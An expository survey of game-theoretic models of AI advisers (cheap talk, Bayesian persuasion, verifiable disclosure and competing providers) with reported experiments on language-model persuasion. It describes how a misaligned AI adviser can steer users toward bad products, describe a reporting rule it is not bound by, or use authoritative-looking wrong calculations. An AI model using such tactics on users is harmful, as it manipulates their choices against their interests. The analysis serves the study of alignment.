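Training must also produce the right order of play. If update frequency works here as it does for spam filters, a designer could get Alice to lead by updating Bob many times for each update of Alice. Updating Alice many times for each update of Bob would make Bob the leader, and the theorem would no longer apply.

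## What does Nash equilibrium predict when the AI's claims bind nobody?

When a shopping assistant calls a laptop good value, it usually makes no promise about how it chose those words. *Information Bargaining* splits a sender's commitment into three parts: choosing a reporting rule before learning the facts, telling the receiver truthfully what the rule is, and then following it. Cheap talk has none of these, so the user has to work out how informative each message is.

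The relevant version of Nash equilibrium is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which covers games in which one side has private information. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) gives its three conditions. The sender's strategy is a best response to the receiver's. The receiver's action after each message is a best response to the belief the receiver then holds. That belief follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies. If p(θ) is the prior probability of state θ and σ(m|θ) is the probability of sending message m in that state, the belief after m is σ(m|θ)p(θ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all states. The rule does not apply to a message that the sender never uses, so the analyst may assign any belief after it.

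### How much talk survives a conflict of interest

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on it. They found that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the number lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

Suppose an AI system recommends how much of a paid service to buy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user's ideal amount θ is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and the AI's ideal is θ + b, where b is its bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between the amount bought and its own ideal. If the AI reports only whether θ is below or above a cutoff t, the user buys the middle of the reported interval, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. At the cutoff the AI must be indifferent between the two reports, so its ideal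 t + b must lie halfway between those amounts, which gives t = 1/2 - 2b. With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the user buys 0.15 or 0.65. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the lower interval vanishes and the AI can convey nothing. With smaller biases, the AI can credibly make finer reports, with up to three intervals at a bias of 0.05 and seven at 0.01.

The AI's bias leaves both the user and the AI worse off. With b = 0.1, the user's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice and zero with full honesty. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that in this model the AI's average loss is always the user's plus b², so it is 0.041 here and would be 0.01 under full honesty. The AI would do better if it reported honestly and the user believed it, but a user who believed every report would give it a reason to exaggerate.

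Babbling, in which the user ignores every message, is also an equilibrium at any bias, and Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, notes that the standard methods for discarding implausible equilibria do not eliminate any in cheap talk. There are still reasons to expect the more informative outcome. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the finest partition. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that this equilibrium survives when misreporting slightly lowers the sender's payoff, while babbling does not unless it is the only equilibrium.

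### Why the adviser's word is worth nothing

In the adviser example it is the only outcome. The adviser wants a sale whatever the quality, and the argument takes four steps.

1. Let β(m) be the probability that the user buys after message m. The adviser earns 1 from any sale, so its expected payoff from sending m is β(m), whether the product is good or bad.
2. The adviser therefore sends only messages for which β(m) takes its highest value, β*.
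3. Suppose β* is above zero. The user is then willing to buy after every message the adviser sends, so the user's belief that the product is good must be at least 0.5 each time.
4. Those beliefs, weighted by how often each message arises, must average to 0.3. Numbers that are all at least 0.5 cannot do so, and β* must be zero.

In equilibrium, the user never buys and both sides get 0. The adviser may still reveal some information, because it is indifferent between messages. It could send one that leaves the user's belief at 0.1 and another that leaves it at 0.4, but neither leads to a purchase.

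So a misaligned adviser deceives nobody on average, and the harm comes from information that never gets through. With honest advice, each side would get 0.3. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, and under mild further conditions, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if the receiver always takes the sender's favourite action. In any other outcome, someone could gain without anyone losing.

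An outcome can be efficient in this sense and still leave the user worse off than honest advice would. If 60 per cent of products were good, the user would buy without any advice and expect a payoff of 0.2, while the adviser would get its maximum of 1. The user would get a bad product four times in ten, even though nobody had deceived them. This outcome is efficient, but with an honest adviser the user would expect 0.6.

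### What deception would take

Sobel distinguishes between lies, deceptive messages and damaging messages. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, given the accepted meaning of the words. A message is deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver's belief closer to the truth, and damaging if another message would have led to a better decision. An adviser that calls every product good lies about the 70 per cent that are bad, but it deceives nobody if the user's belief that a product is good stays at 0.3 whatever the adviser says.

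Counting false statements is a poor test for deception. In the model with a biased AI and a sliding scale, the AI can lead users to make the same purchases with true but vague statements ("between 0.3 and 1") or with exaggerations that users discount. An audit for falsehoods would pass the first system and fail the second, though users fare equally well with both.

Deception requires a user whose beliefs respond to messages, and a rational user can have good reason to respond. Sobel discusses a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased, which leaves more room for deception than if every sender were biased. Suppose 80 per cent of advisers are aligned and report honestly, while the rest call everything good. A product that an adviser calls good is then good with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68 per cent, so the user buys. The user's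 payoff averages 0.16 across all advisers, but it is -0.4 with a misaligned one, which sells every product it is asked about. The user's beliefs are correct on average across the population but badly wrong about the misaligned adviser. If fewer than four in seven advisers were aligned, the user would stop listening and misaligned advisers would sell nothing. The reassuring result above therefore depends on users knowing that the adviser is misaligned.

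A penalty for lying can also introduce deception where there was none. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders whose payoff falls when they lie. In the adviser example, suppose that misreporting the quality lowers the adviser's payoff by k. If k is above 1, lying to make a sale leaves the adviser worse off, so it reports honestly and both sides get 0.3. If k is below 1, the only equilibrium has the adviser calling three in seven bad products good. A "good" report then leaves the user's belief that the product is good at one half, whereas an honest report on the mislabelled products would have brought it to zero. The user buys after a "good" report with probability k, so the adviser's expected payoff is 0.3k and the user still gets nothing. A training penalty for dishonesty that is slightly too weak therefore benefits only the adviser.

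### When the user can check

The result reverses if the adviser can prove that a product is good. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, analysed senders who can withhold information but cannot lie. A sceptical user buys only if the adviser proves that the product is good. An adviser with a good product does so and makes the sale, but one with a bad product cannot. Silence therefore means that the product is bad, so the user is right to be sceptical. Both sides get 0.3, the same as with an aligned adviser.

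No other outcome is possible. If advisers with good products sometimes stayed silent, the user's belief after silence would still be at most 0.3, so the user would not buy. Those advisers would earn 0 by staying silent and 1 by showing the proof.

With more than two levels of quality, disclosure starts with the best sellers and spreads down. Suppose a laptop's battery lasts 5, 10, 15 or 20 hours with equal probability, and the seller profits when buyers expect a longer life. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect 12.5 hours, so sellers of the 15-hour and 20-hour laptops would prove their battery life. Buyers would then expect 7.5 hours from a silent seller, so the seller of the 10-hour laptop would disclose too. That leaves only the 5-hour laptop, and buyers can infer its battery life from the seller's silence.

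Among other conditions, this argument requires the user to know that the AI adviser has evidence to show. Sobel notes that partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium when it is not common knowledge that the sender is informed. If 60 per cent of products are good, as in the earlier case, but the adviser has evidence about only a quarter of products, the user still thinks a product is good with probability 0.53 after silence, and buys it. The adviser can therefore stay silent when its evidence is bad, because the user cannot tell whether it has any. The user's expected payoff is 0.2, the same as if no evidence existed. Disclosure protects this user only when the adviser has evidence about more than a third of products.

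An adviser also won't produce proof that costs more than its commission. If instead the user pays c to check a claim, and the adviser faces no penalty for being caught, the adviser may as well call everything good. The user then has to check every claim and gets 0.3 - c, so checking is worthwhile only if c is below 0.3. To interpret the adviser's silence, the user must know which way the adviser is biased and draw the right conclusion, which people who reason imperfectly may fail to do.

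### Between no commitment and full commitment

Even unverifiable claims can have some influence when the adviser has more than one thing to sell. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, analyse senders whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does. In their leading example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, but the same analysis applies to an AI selling a user two products. One product is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The AI earns 1 for selling product 1 and 2 for selling product 2. The user buys a product only if they are at least 75 per cent sure that it is the good one.

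Honest recommendation is not an equilibrium, because if the user trusted the AI, it would always recommend product 2. The AI can be credible if it makes that recommendation less reliable, by recommending product 2 whenever product 2 is good and also a third of the time when product 1 is good. A recommendation of product 2 is then right 75 per cent of the time, which leaves the user indifferent, and the user follows it half the time. A recommendation of product 1 is always right, and the user always follows it. Either recommendation earns the AI 1 on average, so it has no reason to change how it recommends.

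Their general result uses the sender's value function, which gives the most the sender can earn at each belief the receiver might hold. With cheap talk, the most the sender can earn is given by the quasiconcave envelope of that function, the lowest curve on or above it that has no dips. With two products, the AI earns 1 if the user is confident in product 1, 2 if the user is confident in product 2, and 0 in between. The envelope fills the dip up to 1, the lower of its two sides, and the filling is level because the sender must be indifferent between its messages. A sender with full commitment doesn't have to be indifferent and could earn 5/3. In the adviser example, the value function is 0 below a belief of one half and 1 above it, so there is no dip to fill and cheap talk doesn't help the sender.

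*Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) showed that an expert with obvious motives can credibly compare several dimensions of a problem. This suggests that users should trust an AI's comparisons more than its advice on whether to buy at all. Suppose that the adviser has three products, each good with probability 0.3 independently of the others, and earns the same commission on any of them, so it has no reason to lie about which is best. The product it names is good unless all three are bad, so the user believes it is good with probability 1 - 0.7³, or 66 per cent, and buys it. The user's expected payoff is 0.31, slightly more than from an honest adviser with a single product. The adviser makes a sale every time, including the 34 per cent of cases in which all three are bad and it should have told the user to buy nothing.

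Commitment can also hold only some of the time, as in the model by Fréchette and colleagues. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that a small increase in the probability that the sender can tamper with its report can make the sender's payoff drop suddenly. This happens in the adviser example. With full commitment the adviser can sell 60 per cent of the time. It can still do so if its announced rule binds only four times in seven, because it can make the rule stricter to offset the tampering. Just below that level the user stops believing any report, and sales fall to zero. The user's payoff is 0 both above and below that level. A rule that binds 80 per cent of the time gives the user a lower payoff than a population in which 80 per cent of advisers are aligned, because a misaligned adviser designs the rule to mislead the user as often as it can while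 still being believed.

Repeated interaction can also partly substitute for commitment. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a receiver who never learns whether the advice was right but counts the messages. In the adviser example, the user might accept 300 "buy" recommendations in every 1,000 and treat any beyond that as "don't buy". Likewise, after 700 "don't buy" messages, the user would treat the rest as "buy". The adviser then can't raise its sales by recommending more products. It can only change which products it recommends, and since it earns the same from each, it has no reason to choose the wrong ones. Honest advice therefore becomes an equilibrium, with a payoff of about 0.3 for each side.

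The same method supports a quota of 600, which the adviser fills with the roughly 300 good products and about as many bad ones. The user then breaks even and the adviser gets 0.6, the same as under full commitment. Jain proves that a sender who always wants the same action can reach the full-commitment payoff with a quota. Counting messages restrains the adviser, but whether the user gains depends on the quota.

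This conclusion depends on the solution concept. By chance, the number of good products in 1,000 will typically differ from 300 by a dozen or so. Near the end of a block, the user may therefore have to turn down a product they believe is good because the quota has run out. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules this out because it requires a best response after every message. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos showed in 2022 that under this concept, repetition without feedback gains such an adviser nothing. Jain uses uniform equilibrium, which tolerates mistakes whose average loss is negligible for patient players. The adviser's long-run payoff is therefore 0 under perfect Bayesian equilibrium but can be as much as 0.6 under uniform equilibrium.

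Quotas keep the adviser honest only because it doesn't care which products it sells. If bad products paid even a slightly higher commission, it would fill its quota with those first, and the count of messages would be the same. Someone also has to see enough recommendations to count them. A person who buys a laptop every few years can't, but a regulator or a platform with access to many users' conversations could.

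## How far can an AI steer a user who knows how it selects information?

In the adviser example, an adviser that can say anything sells nothing, because the user has no reason to believe it. If the adviser instead commits to a reporting rule that the user knows, it can sell six of every ten products, twice as many as an honest adviser would, but the user gains nothing from the advice.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model, the sender first commits to a rule for choosing messages. That rule determines what each message means, so there is no babbling equilibrium.

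### The adviser's best rule

We can find the adviser's best rule by searching through the beliefs that rules produce. These beliefs must average to the prior, so Σ_s τ_s μ_s = 0.3, where τ_s is the probability of message s and μ_s is the belief it produces. Any combination of beliefs and probabilities that satisfies this equation comes from some rule, so the adviser can pick whichever one suits it best.

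The adviser earns 0 if the user's belief is below one half and 1 otherwise. If we plot this payoff against the belief, a mixture of two beliefs earns a payoff on the straight line between their points on the graph. The best payoff at each prior is therefore the height of the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of one half, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, whereas the height of the cheap-talk envelope is 0.

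The adviser should produce the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping line, which are 0 with probability 0.4 and one half with probability 0.6. To do so, it recommends every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones. Of 100 products, 30 are good, and it recommends those and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A recommended product is then good with probability one half, so the user is willing to buy it, with an expected payoff of 0.3 - 0.3 = 0. The user is indifferent between buying and not buying, but this tie matters little, since an adviser whose recommendations are right 51 per cent of the time still sells 59 per cent of products and leaves the user with about 0.01.

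In this solution, the user defers completely, following every recommendation. The adviser manipulates the user in the broad sense but does not exploit them.

The adviser is also always right when it advises against a product, so an auditor who checked only its warnings would find no errors. Its recommendations are just reliable enough for the user to follow them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. When she takes an action the sender likes better, she is usually close to indifferent between it and another action.

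The adviser needs commitment because it has to recommend some bad products but not others. Without randomising, it could recommend only the good products and sell 30 per cent, or recommend everything and sell nothing. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows more generally that a sender benefits from commitment if and only if it benefits from randomising, given finitely many states and actions and leaving aside special payoffs. An adviser that randomises must sometimes advise against a bad product when recommending it would make a sale, and only commitment stops it from recommending the product anyway.

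Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication gives the sender more. In the adviser example, a user with correct beliefs buys only if at least half of the products bought are good on average. Only 30 per cent of all products are good, so sales cannot exceed 60 per cent, however the adviser communicates. If a real adviser sold 70 per cent, its users would have to be misinformed or choosing badly.

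### What changes the adviser's incentives

Making the adviser care somewhat about the user may not help. Suppose its payoff is 1 for a sale plus w times the user's payoff. Selling a bad product then earns it 1 - w, which is positive for any w below 1. Even at w = 0.9, the adviser recommends three of every seven bad products, and the user still gets 0. When w is above 1, the adviser becomes honest. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that in other games, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can even reduce communication.

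The shape of the sender's payoff matters more. The sender does best by revealing everything if the payoff is convex in the receiver's belief, and by revealing nothing if it is concave. Suppose a user starts out 30% confident that a product is good, and a designer rewards an AI with the square of the user's final confidence. The AI's average reward is then 0.3 if it discloses everything and 0.09 if it stays silent. If the reward is instead the square root of that confidence, disclosure still yields 0.3 but silence yields 0.55. A designer who controls the training reward could in principle choose the squared version. This would only give the AI an incentive to disclose, though. The model assumes that messages follow the announced rule, and getting an AI to do that may be harder.

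### The floor under the user's payoff

A user who knows the rule and updates correctly cannot expect to do worse than with no advice. If u(a, μ) is the user's expected payoff from action a at belief μ, then

Σ_s τ_s max_a u(a, μ_s) ≥ max_a Σ_s τ_s u(a, μ_s) = max_a u(a, 0.3).

The left side is the payoff from choosing the best action after each message, and the middle is the payoff from choosing one action regardless of the message. The equality holds because expected payoffs are linear in beliefs and the beliefs average to the prior.

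This guarantee may help the user little, because the adviser's best rule can leave the user no better off than with no information from the adviser. This is always so when there are two states and two actions and the adviser prefers the same action in both states. For instance, in the earlier case where 60 per cent of products are good, the adviser does best by revealing nothing.

The floor also holds only on average, and half of the people who buy on the adviser's recommendation end up with a bad product. It compares advice with no advice while holding the user's other information fixed, so someone who would otherwise have gained 0.1 by reading independent reviews is worse off asking the adviser instead. A user who is mistaken about the adviser's rule has no floor. If the user trusts an adviser that in fact recommends everything, the expected payoff is -0.4.

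Users can gain from the advice if the adviser does not know how much evidence each of them needs. Suppose half of users are cautious and lose 3 from a bad product, so they buy only if they are at least 75 per cent sure it is good. An adviser that must use one rule for everyone could recommend enough bad products that its recommendations are right only half the time, but then only ordinary users would buy, and it would sell to 30 per cent of all users. It does better by recommending only one in seven of the bad products, which persuades both groups and raises sales to 40 per cent. Cautious users then get 0 on average and ordinary users get 0.2. If the adviser can tell the two groups apart, it will use a different rule for each, which raises sales to 50 per cent and returns ordinary users to 0. In this example, an assistant that learns how easily each person is convinced removes the only gain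 its users had.

### When the AI advises on many questions at once

Users often rely on an AI for several related judgements, in which case even a misaligned AI may reveal something useful. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much useful information the user can get. In its model, the state of the world is a string of n bits. The AI sees the string and commits to a rule for sending messages. The user guesses every bit and earns 1 for each correct guess, while the AI earns 1 for each guess of 1, right or wrong. For example, the bits could represent n products, where 1 means "good" and the AI wants the user to judge as many as possible to be good.

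Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses the rule that is best for itself, the user's payoff is at most 3/2 times what it would be without advice. This bound holds even if several rules are equally good for the AI and it chooses the one that is best for the user.

The proof first bounds the sum of the two sides' payoffs. If a bit is 1, a guess of 1 earns each side a point and a guess of 0 earns neither side anything. If a bit is 0, exactly one side gets a point, whatever the guess. The two payoffs therefore add up to at most n + P, where P is the expected number of 1s in the string. The higher the payoff the AI can guarantee itself, the lower the maximum the user can get.

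The AI can guarantee itself a reasonable payoff by using a decoy. It draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without saying which is real. The user considers them equally likely, so is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. If a bit is 1 with probability p, this happens with probability 2p - p². For a single product with p = 0.3 that is 0.51, not far below the 0.6 from the adviser's best rule. The best rule must earn at least as much as the decoy. Subtracting the decoy's payoff from n + P and simplifying gives

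R_max ≤ (n + R_0)/2.

Without advice, the user can get at least half the bits right on average, so n is at most 2R_0 and the ratio is at most 3/2.

The inequality limits how much the user can gain from a misaligned AI. An honest AI would give the user the full n, so a misaligned AI adds at most half of what an honest one would. Despite the word "guarantees" in the title, the inequality does not guarantee any gain, and the user's guaranteed minimum is still R_0.

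If the bits are independent, the user gains nothing. The AI can apply the adviser's rule to each bit separately. For a bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, it again recommends 1 in three sevenths of the cases where the bit is 0. Yachbes and Tardos also bound the gain when the bits are nearly independent. If every string has at least 1 - η times the probability it would have under independence, the ratio is at most 1 + 2η.

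Correlation between the bits can help the user because one message changes beliefs about all the bits at once, so the AI can't always bring each belief to one half. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which the user gets 3.1 bits right without advice and 3.9 under one of the AI's best rules, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The tightest upper bound on this ratio therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

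Even this gain depends on the AI breaking a tie in the user's favor. In the example, five of the six bits are 1 with probability exactly one half, so a user who hears nothing is already willing to guess 1 on all five. The AI therefore earns 5 points, its maximum, by staying silent. It is indifferent between a rule that gives the user 3.9 and one that gives 3.1, and the ratio of 39/31 assumes that it picks the first.

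### Language models as senders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested models in a setting inspired by this theory. One model argued for a claim, and another, the receiver, reported its position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The 475 test cases came from four collections of human arguments and debates. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver's position by an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 over three. The corresponding averages were 0.14 and 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.06 and 0.62 for GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

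Reinforcement learning helped weaker senders. It raised the three-round gain of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.21 to 0.38. But the receiver mattered at least as much as the sender. Before training, the same small model moved a Mistral receiver by 1.21 points in one round, five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama receiver.

These results show that the models were persuasive, but they are weak evidence of Bayesian persuasion. The senders did not commit to a rule that the receivers knew. If a receiver updates correctly, its beliefs must average to the prior, so they cannot move in the sender's favour on average. Its actions can, as the adviser's sales show, but only because a small change in belief can change a decision. With seven ordered positions, a large average shift suggests that the receiver was too easily swayed. Cheng and You asked 45 people to assess 149 of the transcripts,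 and found that the receiver's changes of position were mostly reasonable in direction and size. This suggests that the individual exchanges were realistic, but people reading one transcript at a time can't tell whether beliefs average to the prior across cases.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, came closer to the theory by having the persuader describe its information rule during the conversation. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that the seller lies about bad cars 80 per cent of the time. The buyer can then work out how likely a car is to be good after a favourable report. With the adviser example's prior of 0.3, a favourable report would justify a purchase only if the seller lied about bad cars at most 3/7 of the time, or about 43 per cent.

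One version of the method included explicit calculations, and another put the same reasoning in everyday language. He and colleagues compared both with a simple persuader and with one that used rhetorical tactics such as emotional appeals. In 1,000 scenarios where DeepSeek-V3.1 was the persuader and had the relevant probabilities and payoffs, the version with calculations succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the everyday version 85 per cent, the rhetorical persuader 38 per cent and the simple one 21 per cent. When the models had to work out the probabilities and payoffs themselves, the everyday version did best, at 98 per cent, and the gaps were smaller.

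To test whether the reasoning itself was persuasive, He and colleagues replaced the calculations with wrong or irrelevant ones in the same format. The persuader and the listener were both DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Calculations in the message | Listener told about Bayesian persuasion | Listener not told |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant to the decision | 75% | 47% |
| Incorrect | 56% | 26% |

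The listeners evidently noticed many of the errors. But irrelevant calculations worked almost as well as correct ones, so much of the effect seems to come from numbers making a message sound authoritative. Some of the 25 AI researchers who judged the messages also said that the calculations gave a sense of authority, even if they had not fully checked them. The judges preferred the messages based on Bayesian persuasion in 63 per cent of pairwise comparisons.

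Another test tripled the loss from a bad outcome, which should make a careful listener demand much stronger evidence. Acceptance fell from 96 to 31 per cent for the version with calculations, but only from 58 to 50 per cent for the everyday version. He and colleagues describe the smaller drop as robustness, but for the person receiving the advice it means that higher stakes made little difference.

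The larger problem is that nothing binds the persuader to the rule it describes. In the framework of He and colleagues, the persuader knows the facts when it speaks, so it can describe whatever rule makes its message most convincing. This description is cheap talk, and a listener who understood the situation would have no reason to believe it. The high success rates show that models tend to accept a stated rule as a real one. If people do the same, an AI could gain the benefits of commitment without being bound by its stated rule, and users would lose the minimum payoff that the theory guarantees them.

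### Language models as receivers

Researchers increasingly use language models to stand in for people in such tests, so it matters how closely the models follow Bayes's rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), using records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. They split each trial into pieces of evidence and revealed these to a model over three rounds. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other. After each round the model decided whether to convict.

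A Bayesian court may change its verdict as it hears evidence, but its final verdict should not depend on the order. After one round, GPT-5 convicted in 87 per cent of trials when the strongest evidence for the prosecution came first, and in 22 per cent when it came last. The model had heard different evidence in the two conditions, so this gap is not a sign of bias. But Cheng and colleagues found that every model violated the order-independence that Bayes's rule requires, even when the prompt told it to follow the rule. They compare this to the human habit of discounting evidence that contradicts an early conclusion. That explanation doesn't fit perfectly, since they also report that conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong.

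Cheng and colleagues could calculate the correct belief on trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. On those trials, the beliefs reported by large models correlated moderately with the correct ones, and those reported by small models correlated less. Prompts could also make large models imitate particular human biases, such as giving too much weight to new evidence, but small models did this unreliably.

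Training made the small models better at following formulas for updating beliefs. The researchers tested three of them on formulas with more extreme settings than in training, and measured how far each model's stated belief was from the one its formula implied. The average error fell from 0.24 to 0.18 for a Llama model, from 0.27 to 0.17 for a Qwen model and from 0.28 to 0.23 for a Mistral model. The remaining errors are still large enough to matter in persuasion games, because the adviser's best rule puts the user's belief exactly on the threshold for buying. A simulated user whose belief is too low by even 0.01 would never buy, so a test with such users could badly misjudge how much a committed adviser can sell.

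### Do people respond to commitment?

The most direct evidence about people comes from a laboratory experiment in which Fréchette and colleagues had 70 students play a version of the prosecutor's game for 25 rounds each, with a new partner every round. The computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Senders used sliders to set the probability of each message for each colour, and could not change these probabilities afterwards. Receivers saw the probabilities before guessing.

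In theory, the sender should always report a red ball as red, and report a blue ball as red half the time. After a "red" message, the receiver then believes that the ball is red with probability one half, and guesses red. In the last ten rounds, receivers responded to the strength of the evidence, but less than perfect Bayesians would have. They guessed red 57 per cent of the time when the correct probability of red was at least one half, and 11 per cent when it was lower, whereas perfect Bayesians would have done so 100 and 0 per cent of the time. The message's label also affected their guesses, although only the sender's reporting rule should matter. When the evidence justified guessing red, they did so 62 per cent of the time after a "red" message and 38 per cent after a "blue" one.

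Their reluctance limits what a sender can achieve. Fréchette and colleagues cite two other experiments, by Nguyen and by Au and Li, in which receivers with a belief of exactly one half guessed in the sender's favour only about half the time. Against the receivers in their own experiment, the best rule for senders was somewhat more honest than the theory predicts, but not fully honest. In the adviser example, users can gain by holding out for better odds. If all users insisted on being 60 per cent sure, the adviser would sell 50 per cent of products instead of 60, and users would get 0.1 instead of 0.

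Senders varied widely. About 35 per cent of their choices were close to the predicted rule, with an average of 52 per cent of blue balls reported truthfully. Another 29 per cent were nearly honest, and 24 per cent revealed almost nothing. The correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideal Bayesian receiver, which measures how informative a rule is, averaged 0.41, against a predicted 0.50. Senders were therefore roughly as informative on average as the theory predicts, although only about a third of individual choices were close to the predicted rule.

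Fréchette and colleagues then tested their model of partial commitment by varying the chance that the sender could secretly revise the rule. As the theory predicts, senders who could misreport the colour revealed more when setting the public rule than when revising it, and receivers paid more attention to the public rule when it was more likely to bind. Stronger commitment also had opposite effects depending on whether claims could be checked, as the model predicts.

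However, the effects were smaller than predicted. Under full commitment, senders should be equally informative whether or not they can lie, but they revealed more when they could not. Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of this gap to "commitment blind" senders, who behaved as though they had no commitment power. Such a sender discloses everything when lying is impossible, but otherwise lies freely. For AI products, this suggests that making claims checkable could help users even where it should make no difference in theory.

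Receivers also adjusted too little to the sender's level of commitment. Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers were too sceptical when senders could lie but had substantial commitment, whereas earlier experiments on cheap talk, where senders have no commitment, had mostly found receivers too trusting. If AI users behave the same way, they will trust an uncommitted assistant more than they should and a committed one less. They may also find it harder than the students did to tell the two apart, because the experiment showed the students the sender's rule and the exact chance that it would bind.

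## Does competition between AI systems protect the user?

A user may gain nothing from a single committed adviser, and whether a second one helps depends on its payoffs. If both advisers earn 1 from any sale, whoever prompted it, they can both use the rule that sells 60 per cent of products, and neither can do better. But if the second adviser gains whenever the user doesn't buy, it will expose the bad products that the first one recommends, and the user will be fully informed.

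Collina and colleagues ask when a market of misaligned providers protects the user. In their game, several providers commit to conversation rules. The user sees these rules, talks to the providers, and best responds. The providers all have the same information, and their payoffs depend on the facts and the user's action. They are Stackelberg leaders towards the user but play a Nash equilibrium among themselves.

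### Biases that cancel

Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and U_i(a, y) the payoff of provider i. The main assumption is that there are weights w_i ≥ 0 that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ_i w_i U_i(a, y) + c - u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

In other words, some weighted average of the providers' payoffs matches the user's to within ε, apart from a constant. The set of all weighted averages of the providers' payoffs is their convex hull. No single provider has to be well aligned, and nobody has to know the weights.

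Suppose a doctor consults two of Collina and colleagues' medical models, backed by rival drug companies, and 60 per cent of patients do best on drug A and the rest on drug B. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each model gets the doctor's payoff, plus 2 if the doctor prescribes its backer's drug. A model therefore gets more when its backer's drug goes to the wrong patient (2) than when the rival's drug goes to the right one (1). But every prescription gives the extra 2 to exactly one model, so the models' average payoff is always the doctor's payoff plus 1. The condition therefore holds with equal weights and ε = 0.

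If both advisers say nothing, the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone, which gives adviser A 2.6 and adviser B 0.6. Adviser B can raise its payoff to 1.8 by reporting truthfully which drug suits each patient, so silence is not an equilibrium. The report lowers adviser A's payoff by 0.4, and adviser A can't prevent it.

### Why every equilibrium is good for the user

The general theorem compares the user's payoff with V, the payoff from a single perfectly aligned provider. The user-optimal rule is the rule that provider would choose. The theorem also requires that if one provider switches to this rule, the outcome doesn't depend on which provider switched. This holds if the rule lets the user learn the best action, because the user then takes that action whichever provider revealed it. The proof starts from any equilibrium.

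1. Suppose one provider switches to the user-optimal rule. The user could ignore all the others, so the user's payoff is now at least V.
2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this switch, so E_switch[U_i] ≤ E_eq[U_i] for every i.
3. The outcome after the switch doesn't depend on who makes it, so we can multiply each inequality by w_i and add them up: E_switch[Σ_i w_i U_i] ≤ E_eq[Σ_i w_i U_i].
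4. By the convex-hull condition, the left side is at least V - c - ε and the right side is at most E_eq[u] - c + ε.
5. The constant cancels, which leaves E_eq[u] ≥ V - 2ε.

If the user were getting less than this, at least one provider would gain by offering better advice.

Competition protects the user only if the providers respond to each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom plans as if the other didn't exist. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge already leans towards conviction. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, yet the judge gets only 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone.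 Asking two models with opposite biases is therefore not enough to protect the user if their makers ignore each other.

### Users who pick one provider, and users who make mistakes

In a variant of the game, the user evaluates all the providers and then uses only the best one, as a company might when it signs with a single AI firm. The guarantee is again V - 2ε. It no longer needs the extra condition about who switches, because only the chosen provider's rule affects the outcome.

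In another variant, the user reports honest beliefs in each round and then chooses by quantal response. The guarantee becomes V - 2ε - δ, where V is now this user's payoff from one provider using a given informative rule, and δ limits how much the outcome can depend on which provider adopts that rule. If the rule lets the user estimate the payoff of every action to within e, δ is at most exp(4λe) - 1. Noisy choice lowers the user's payoff by at most ln(n)/λ, where n is the number of actions. With two actions, e = 0.01 and payoffs between 0 and 1, δ is at most 0.22 and the loss from noise is at most 0.14 at λ = 5. At λ = 20, the bound on the loss from noise falls to 0.03, but the bound on δ rises above 1, so the guaranteed payoff falls below 0. A more precise user makes fewer mistakes but gets a weaker guarantee, because small differences in belief change the user's choice more sharply.

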